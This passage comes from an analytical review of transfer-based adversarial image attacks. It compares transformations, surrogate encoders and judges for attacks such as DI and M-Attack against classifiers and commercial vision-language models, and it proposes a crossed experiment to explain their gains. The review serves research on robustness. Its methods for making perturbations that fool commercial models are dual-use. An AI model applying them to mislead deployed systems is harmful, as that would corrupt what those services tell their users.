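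In the study's regression for untargeted success on the object task, the choice of attack explained about 24% of the variation, the surrogate's training about 1%, and its depth almost none. The regression estimates one effect per attack, averaged over the ResNets, so it can't show whether an attack's advantage varies with the surrogate. A separate regression on four VGG surrogates suggests that it does, since FGSM's lead over PGD was 15.3 points, more than twice its lead with the ResNets. Architecture may not be the only cause, because all the VGGs were pretrained and used ordinary training images, while the ResNet figure also averages over other kinds of training.

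### Removing the transformation

More recent studies test attacks on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text. These models usually have an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker uses an open encoder as the surrogate, often a version of CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. In these targeted attacks, the attacker alters a photograph until its embedding resembles that of a different picture, and the attack succeeds if the target model describes that other picture.

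*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a transformation can help against an undisclosed target. Its attack, M-Attack, randomly crops the image at each step and enlarges the crop to full size. Like DI, it uses one random copy per step. With three CLIP encoders as surrogates, 100 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255, M-Attack's success rate averaged 67% across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

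Most attacks failed without the crop. Replacing the crop with rotations or shifts worked reasonably well, but random colour changes did much worse. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing which part of the picture the encoder receives.

An attack may do poorly on these models even if it uses a transformation that does well on public classifiers. SSA, which changes an image's spatial frequencies, was one of the stronger transformations in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. SSA-CWA combines it with an attack on several surrogates, but its success rate averaged only 6% on the same three commercial models. This doesn't show that SSA's gain disappears, because SSA-CWA used different surrogates from M-Attack and the comparison includes no version without SSA.

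In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of averaging the gradient over ten crops at each step, as their M-Attack-V2 does. Going back to one crop per step, with the same four CLIP encoders, lowered success by 14 points on one commercial model and 11 on another.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The test used 100 pairs of images, so a difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of about 7 points. On one model, the full attack scored 60% in the main comparison but 68% in the ablation, an unexplained gap nearly as large as the 11-point effect. But success was also lower on both models under a separate keyword-based measure, which makes a chance result less likely.

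Extra computation may account for some of the benefit. M-Attack-V2 with 100 steps beat the original M-Attack with 500, but it still computed gradients on twice as many crops.

Zhao and colleagues explain the benefit as noise removal. They treat each crop's gradient as the sum of a part that all crops share and a part specific to that crop. For an average over $K$ crops, they give the bound

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k\right)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\bar\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

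where $g_k$ is the gradient from crop $k$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single crop's gradient, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the crop-specific parts. If those parts are uncorrelated, ten crops cut the variance to a tenth. If $\bar\rho$ is 0.2, the bound falls only to 28% of the original variance, and more crops can't bring it below 20%. The bound describes only the surrogates, so it leaves open whether the target's gradient contains the part that the crops share.

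The team also found that gradients from consecutive steps of M-Attack had a cosine similarity near zero, even though the crops overlapped heavily. Averaging and the other changes in M-Attack-V2 raised it to about 0.2. They attribute the low similarity to the fixed grid of patches in a vision transformer, where a small shift changes the contents of every patch. In their example, two heavily overlapping crops produce similar gradient patterns in ResNet-50 but very different ones in a transformer.

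Jiang and Chen found the opposite ranking, with a steadier gradient for ViT-B/16 than for ResNet-50 under tiny random pixel changes. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different losses and one measured image encoders while the other measured classifiers. A network's gradient may be steady when pixels change slightly but unsteady when the image moves. If so, steadiness under pixel noise may not predict well how much averaging over crops or shifts would help, and how noisy a surrogate's gradient is would depend partly on the transformation.

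### Changing the surrogate encoders

M-Attack's success depends heavily on its surrogates, and the most useful surrogate depends on the target. Li and colleagues kept the crop and removed one of the three CLIP encoders at a time. Removing ViT-B/32 changed success on two of the three commercial models by −4 and +3 points, which could easily be chance with 100 images, but cut it from 26% to 3% on the third. Removing the largest encoder lowered success by 29 and 39 points on the first two models and by 9 points on the third.

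Zhao and colleagues also improved M-Attack-V2 by adding two surrogate encoders from outside the CLIP family, which raised its average success on three commercial models by about 10 points. The attack gained nearly as much from this as from averaging over ten crops, though the two experiments used different sets of targets.

A smaller experiment in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that process images, had a similar result. Attacks made on a single open vision-language model succeeded on GPT-4o 13% or 16% of the time, depending on which of two models was used. Using both as surrogates raised success to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%. The paper calls these rounded figures descriptive, so they're better evidence that the effect is large than of its exact size.

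*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) presents UnivIntruder, an attack that makes a single perturbation meant to work on many images. One experiment removed all the transformations, and a separate one replaced the surrogate, CLIP, with SigLIP or ImageBind, two other models that link images with text. The paper concludes that the attack's design and CLIP's own properties are both critical.

The experiments here change either the transformation or the surrogates and hold the other fixed, so they can show that each matters, but not whether a transformation's gain from one surrogate would carry over to another. For example, M-Attack's crop might help just as much with SigLIP as with CLIP, even if attacks using SigLIP succeeded less often overall.

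### Shared encoders

A high success rate on a vision-language model may partly come from the target sharing an image encoder with the surrogate. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its surrogate, and two of its open targets, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, contain that encoder. The attack therefore has access to the gradients of their image encoder, though not of their language components. These tests are closer to white-box attacks than tests on Qwen2.5-VL or Kimi-VL, which have different encoders.

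In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the target's encoder was CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. The paper treats this comparison as a preliminary check. It suggests that the attack partly exploits features specific to CLIP, though success on the other encoders remains substantial.

Companies generally don't disclose which encoder their models use. If a commercial model contains CLIP or a similar encoder, a transformation could appear to help an attack transfer to an unknown architecture when it has only helped against a familiar one. Similar training data could have the same effect even if the encoders differ.

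### Judges, updates and tuning

Success in these studies also depends on how a judge scores the model's answers. For M-Attack, the target model describes both the altered photograph and the picture it is supposed to resemble, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counts as success, although the judge's instructions define scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar".

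In a larger test on 1,000 images, average success over the same three commercial models was 61% at a threshold of 0.3, 37% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.9. On one model, M-Attack narrowly lost to an older attack, AnyAttack, at 0.3 and narrowly beat it at 0.4. A gain from a transformation could also depend on the threshold. In the 2026 study, one of the commercial targets was also the judge, so any bias in how it describes or compares pictures could affect both its answers and the scoring.

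Results also go out of date as companies replace their models. M-Attack's success rate was 95% on one company's model in the 2025 paper but 40% on a newer model from the same company in the 2026 paper. On another company's models, it rose from 29% to 85%. The two papers also used different judges, which may explain some of the difference. Zhao and colleagues note that providers also update models behind the same public interface, so a later test may not reproduce the original numbers. A measured gain is therefore reliable only if the attack was tested with and without the transformation on the same model at about the same time.

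Researchers can also tune an attack on the same services they report results for. Li and colleagues used a different step size for one of their three main targets because M-Attack generally did better on that model with it. They needed the target's answers to make that choice, so the result on that model may overstate how well M-Attack would do on a service its designers had never queried.

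## An experiment that would separate the explanations

A crossed design is needed to test whether a transformation that helps one surrogate also helps another. The experimenter runs every attack from every surrogate and tests the resulting images on every target. The design below is a proposal, not a published protocol, although separate studies have already used many of its parts.

### Every surrogate against every target

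The design needs a pool of networks. Each one takes a turn as the surrogate while the others serve as targets, as in TA-Bench. The photographs and the base attack stay the same throughout. The pool varies in four ways:

- Random initial weights: several networks share an architecture and training data and differ only in their starting weights. They show how much a gain moves when nothing meaningful has changed.
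- Architecture: the pool includes convolutional networks, transformers and at least one network that is neither.
- Training data: some networks learn from one half of ImageNet's photographs and some from the other half. They all learn the same categories, but a surrogate and target from different halves have no photographs in common.
- Adversarial training: each architecture appears with ordinary training and with several strengths of adversarial training.

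Public networks could fill much of the pool, but they often differ in several of these ways at once. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but not a training procedure. Li and colleagues added SE, an attack that alters the gradient computation inside a transformer, to their best combination of transformations. This raised average success by 18.0 points with DeiT-B as the surrogate and 9.0 with BEiT-B, but lowered it by 3.2 with ViT-B. SE doesn't transform the input, but the result shows how much an attack's gain can vary between surrogates with the same architecture.

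Using a network as a surrogate takes much more computation than using it as a target, which may be why most benchmarks have so few surrogates. Suppose the experiment uses 40 networks and runs eight attacks on 1,000 photographs at three budgets, with 200 gradients per image. Making the images takes 192 million gradient computations. Testing them on all the other networks takes about 37 million predictions, each of which requires less computation than a gradient. Smaller images would reduce the computation, but DI's effects were several times smaller on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, so an experiment with small images might fail to detect the effect.

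### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement | Averaging removes noise | The gain depends on the surrogate | The test protocol produces the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | Positive if most surrogates have noisy gradients | Changes with the mix of surrogates | Near zero under equal conditions |
| Spread over surrogates | Follows gradient noise | Large even among equally noisy surrogates | Small under equal conditions |
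| Ranking of attacks | Mostly stable, with smaller gaps on steady surrogates | Changes with the surrogate | Follows compute and tuning, with near ties once these are equal |
| Likeness of surrogate and target | Little effect on the gain | Larger gain when the two are alike | Little effect on the gain |
| Gain at equal compute | Plain noise averaging achieves most of it | Remains for some surrogates and not others | Mostly disappears |

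These explanations can each account for part of the same gain, so the experiment should measure the parts and not just pick a winner. For one surrogate and one target, let $A_T$ be the success rate of an attack that uses $n$ transformed copies per step. Let $A_{\mathrm{noise}}$ be the rate when the attack averages $n$ copies with plain random noise, and $A_{\mathrm{steps}}$ the rate when MI-FGSM spends the same total number of gradients on extra steps. If $A_{\mathrm{MI}}$ is the rate for ordinary MI-FGSM, the gain is exactly

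$$D_T=\underbrace{(A_T-A_{\mathrm{noise}})}_{\text{transformation}}+\underbrace{(A_{\mathrm{noise}}-A_{\mathrm{steps}})}_{\text{averaging}}+\underbrace{(A_{\mathrm{steps}}-A_{\mathrm{MI}})}_{\text{computation}}.$$

The averaging part should be the largest if noise removal explains the gain, and the computation part should be the largest if the gain comes from extra computation of any kind. Surrogate dependence could appear in any part as a large change between surrogates.

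The computation part may well be negative, because Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks converge within ten steps and can get worse after that. Extra gradients would then help only if the attack averages them. Their comparison of DI with noise averaging gives a rough idea of the transformation part. With 20 copies each, DI did about 8 points better from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50. Some of those 8 points may still come from noise removal, since resizing could cancel noise that small pixel changes leave in place.

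Noise removal and surrogate dependence are harder to tell apart, because adversarial training usually also makes a network's gradient steady. A regression over all the pairs could separate them:

$$D_T(s,t)=\mu_T+\beta_T N(s)+\gamma_T R(s)+\lambda_T K(s,t)+u_T(s)+v_T(t)+e_T(s,t).$$

Here $N$ is the noise in the surrogate's gradient, $R$ is the strength of its adversarial training, and $K$ is the similarity between surrogate and target, all centered on their pool averages. The remaining differences between surrogates are $u_T$, those between targets are $v_T$, and $e_T$ is the residual for each surrogate-target pair. If the gain comes from noise removal, $\beta_T$ should be positive and $\gamma_T$ near zero. If it depends on the surrogate, $\gamma_T$ or $\lambda_T$ should be clearly nonzero, or $u_T$ should vary widely.

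The regression can separate the effect of gradient noise from that of adversarial training only if the pool includes both adversarially trained networks with noisy gradients and ordinary networks with very steady ones. The ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 is of the first kind, and DI reduces transfer from it, but a single network could be a fluke, so the pool needs several like it.

An unbalanced pool can give a misleading answer. Across the six networks in Jiang and Chen's training-strength series, the correlation between gradient consistency and DI's gain was −0.87. Only one of the six had ordinary training, and without that network the correlation was −0.33.

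The experiment should also measure likeness by more than architecture, because similar training can evidently make two networks alike in a way that affects transfer. When Zhao and colleagues replaced an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate with an adversarially trained one, success on an adversarially trained target rose from 22.1% to 62.0%, while success on an ordinary DenseNet-121 fell slightly, from 79.6% to 77.7%. The agreement between the surrogate's and target's gradients before any transformation would measure $K$ directly.

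### A worked example with eight gains

The gains that Jiang and Chen measured for DI from two ResNet-50s form a very small crossed design, with two surrogates and four targets.

| | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the standard surrogate | +14.6 | +14.3 | +13.2 | +16.3 | +14.60 |
| Gain from the robust surrogate | −5.1 | −6.8 | −13.1 | −16.2 | −10.30 |
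| Target's average | +4.75 | +3.75 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +2.15 |
| Target's shift from +2.15 | +2.6 | +1.6 | −2.1 | −2.1 | 0 |
| Remainder, standard surrogate | −2.6 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +3.8 | 0 |

The average gain over all surrogate-target pairs is +2.15 points. The standard surrogate's average is 12.45 points above this and the robust surrogate's is 12.45 below, while the target averages span only 4.7 points. The remainder is the part of a pair's gain that the overall average, the surrogate and the target don't account for. For each target, the two surrogates' remainders are equal in size and opposite in sign. The gain from the standard surrogate to ConvNeXt-B, for example, is 2.15 (overall average) + 12.45 (surrogate) − 2.1 (target) + 3.8 (remainder) = 16.3 points.

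The surrogate accounts for 93% of the variation, measured as squared deviations from the overall average, the target for 3%, and the particular pairing of the two for 4%. Jiang and Chen chose these surrogates for their contrast, so the 93% isn't a general estimate. Two ordinary networks would probably have given a much smaller share.

The average of +2.15 describes neither surrogate. The target averages are also misleading, since ConvNeXt-B's +0.05 averages the largest gain and the largest loss in the table. The two surrogates differ by 32.5 points on ConvNeXt-B and 19.7 on Inception-v3, so how much the surrogate matters depends considerably on the target.

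Extra computation can't explain these gains, because DI uses one gradient per step, as MI-FGSM does. But we can't tell from the eight numbers whether the cause is noise removal or an effect of adversarial training. The standard surrogate has the noisier gradient and also wasn't adversarially trained, so both explanations predict the observed signs.

### Why two surrogates are too few

Treating +2.15 as DI's average gain across surrogates in general assumes that half of all surrogates are robust. If one in ten were robust, the same figures would give an average of +12.1, and if three in four were, −4.1. An experimenter therefore has to say which population of surrogates the average is meant to describe.

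Even with a defined population, two surrogates give almost no information about how much the gain varies across it. A standard 95% interval for the average gain, calculated from +14.6 and −10.3, runs from about −156 to +160 points, even though no gain can be larger than 100.

Five surrogates already give a much better estimate than one. In Jiang and Chen's test on new surrogates, the five standard networks gained between 9.8 and 23.3 points, with an average of 15.3 and a standard deviation of 5.0. If they were a random sample of standard networks, the 95% interval for the average gain would be about 9 to 22 points. With the same standard deviation, 20 surrogates would narrow the interval to about 2.4 points either side of the average. The five aren't a random sample, since they are all well-known architectures, but the calculation gives a reasonable idea of how large the pool should be.

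Repeating an attack with new random resizes adds little variation by comparison. Over five repeats from the two ResNet-50s, the standard deviation of DI's average success rate was 0.5 points or less.

The uncertainty in the final result has to cover images, targets and surrogates. Bootstrapping estimates it by resampling the data many times with replacement and recalculating the average each time. Resampling only the images shows how the result might change with other photographs on the same networks. For the five standard surrogates, the resulting intervals extend 1.4 to 2.0 points either side of each gain, much less than the uncertainty from having only five surrogates.

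The choice of targets can matter even when a study averages over several. When Jiang and Chen resampled both targets and images, the interval for the robust ResNet-50's average over targets was 9.7 points wide, compared with 5.1 when they resampled only images for a single target, ConvNeXt-B. In a CIFAR-10 comparison, adding one robust target to two standard ones reduced the gap between DI's effects on standard and robust surrogates from 8.4 points to 5.9.

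They didn't resample surrogates, and resampling would hardly have worked with only two. A quarter of the draws would contain only the standard surrogate and give +14.6, a quarter would contain only the robust one and give −10.3, and the other half would contain both and give +2.15.

In a larger pool, five ResNet-50s that differ only in their starting weights shouldn't count as five independent architectures, so the resampling should draw whole groups of related networks. It should also leave out any pair in which a network is its own target.

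### Controls and what they rule out

The experiment would compare each transformation with plain noise averaging and with extra steps, using the same number of gradients, to rule out extra computation as the explanation. Li and colleagues made the noise comparison for VT and similar comparisons for IR and TAIG, two other attacks that average gradients over altered copies. In all three cases, simple averaging with the same kind of alteration and the same number of gradients transferred better on average. They conclude that averaging may be the effective part of these attacks, rather than the ideas their designers emphasised.

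The experiment also needs a strong base attack, because a new method may only repeat what existing ones already do. The feature-based attack NAA raised average success across TA-Bench's ten surrogates by 18.9 points over I-FGSM, a weak base, but lowered average success by 0.2 points when added to the best combination of transformations.

The experimenter would choose the number of copies, the step size and the amount of noise on one set of networks, with the same tuning effort for every attack, and report results on another set, to keep any attack from gaining an advantage by fitting its settings to the test networks. If the two sets contain closely related networks, some overfitting can remain, so it is safer to hold out whole families, for example by tuning on convolutional networks and testing on transformers, then doing the reverse.

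A setting can fail outside the data used to choose it. Jiang and Chen's consistency rule used a threshold of 0.92, which worked for the new ImageNet surrogates. But the four standard CIFAR-10 networks scored from 0.872 to 0.937, so the rule classified two of them as robust.

Subtracting clean error, the mistakes a target makes without any attack, keeps those mistakes from counting as attack successes. The simplest way to do this is to count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

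Some studies keep only images that every network classifies correctly. This gives every surrogate-target pair the same images, but it favours easy ones, especially if the pool includes robust networks. One robust ResNet-50 in Jiang and Chen's tests misclassified 35% of unaltered images, all of which this filter would remove. Reporting the count with and without the filter would show whether it changes the result.

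Running the attacks at several perturbation budgets would test whether a gain appears only when the perturbation is large. Adding a limit on the total change to the image would test whether an attack gains by using more of the change allowed at each pixel.

Li and colleagues tested such a limit. FIA still beat NAA from the same two surrogates as under the per-pixel limit, and NAA still beat FIA from the other eight. This makes it more likely that the reversal comes from the surrogates rather than from how each attack uses its budget.

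DI's gain differed so much between two software libraries that the experimenter should run at least a few pairs in both and find the cause before trusting either result. The target models should also apply their usual resizing and cropping. When Li and colleagues restored these steps, the targets' average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.2% to 87.8%.

Fixing predictions in advance prevents researchers from choosing an explanation after seeing the results. Jiang and Chen protected theirs with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, but they acknowledge that no outside party recorded when they did this. A public registry would provide that record. The registered plan should state what result would count against each explanation. One such result would be plain averaging doing as well as a transformation on every held-out family.

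### Which studies meet which controls

The table covers the studies that come closest to the design. A dash means that the study doesn't report the control.

| Control | Jiang and Chen | Li and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several surrogates | Yes, standard and robust | Yes, ten standard and one robust | Four convolutional | ResNet-50 in the main tests |
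| Surrogates that differ only in initial weights | – | – | – | – |
| Equal gradients | Yes for DI | Yes for transformations | Yes for transformations | Equal steps only |
| Comparison with noise averaging | – | Yes for VT | Yes, using VT | Not at equal compute |
| Tuning and testing on separate networks | Partly, for the consistency rule | Partly, with 15 new targets | – | – |
| Whole families held out from tuning | – | – | – | – |
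| Clean error removed | In some results | Yes | For convolutional targets | – |
| Several budgets | 4/255 and 16/255 | 8/255 and a limit on total change | 8/255 and 16/255 | 16/255 only |
| Predictions fixed in advance | Yes | – | – | – |
| Resampling | Images and targets | – | – | – |

Of the four studies, Li and colleagues' is closest to this experiment in how it crosses surrogates with targets, and Jiang and Chen's is closest in how it handles uncertainty and advance predictions. None of the four varies only the initial weights, holds out whole families from tuning, or resamples surrogates. The strongest recent transformations, including SIA, BSR and OPS, appear only in the two 2026 studies, and neither compares them at equal compute.

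A smaller version of the experiment could use existing networks. Li and colleagues have released code that runs attacks from ten standard surrogates, and the robust networks that Jiang and Chen used are also public. Running DI, SIA, BSR, OPS and plain noise averaging from all of these, with the same number of gradient computations for each attack, would test whether the newer transformations keep their lead and whether their gains also reverse on robust surrogates. Separating the effects of architecture and training data, or measuring how much initial weights matter, would still require training new networks.
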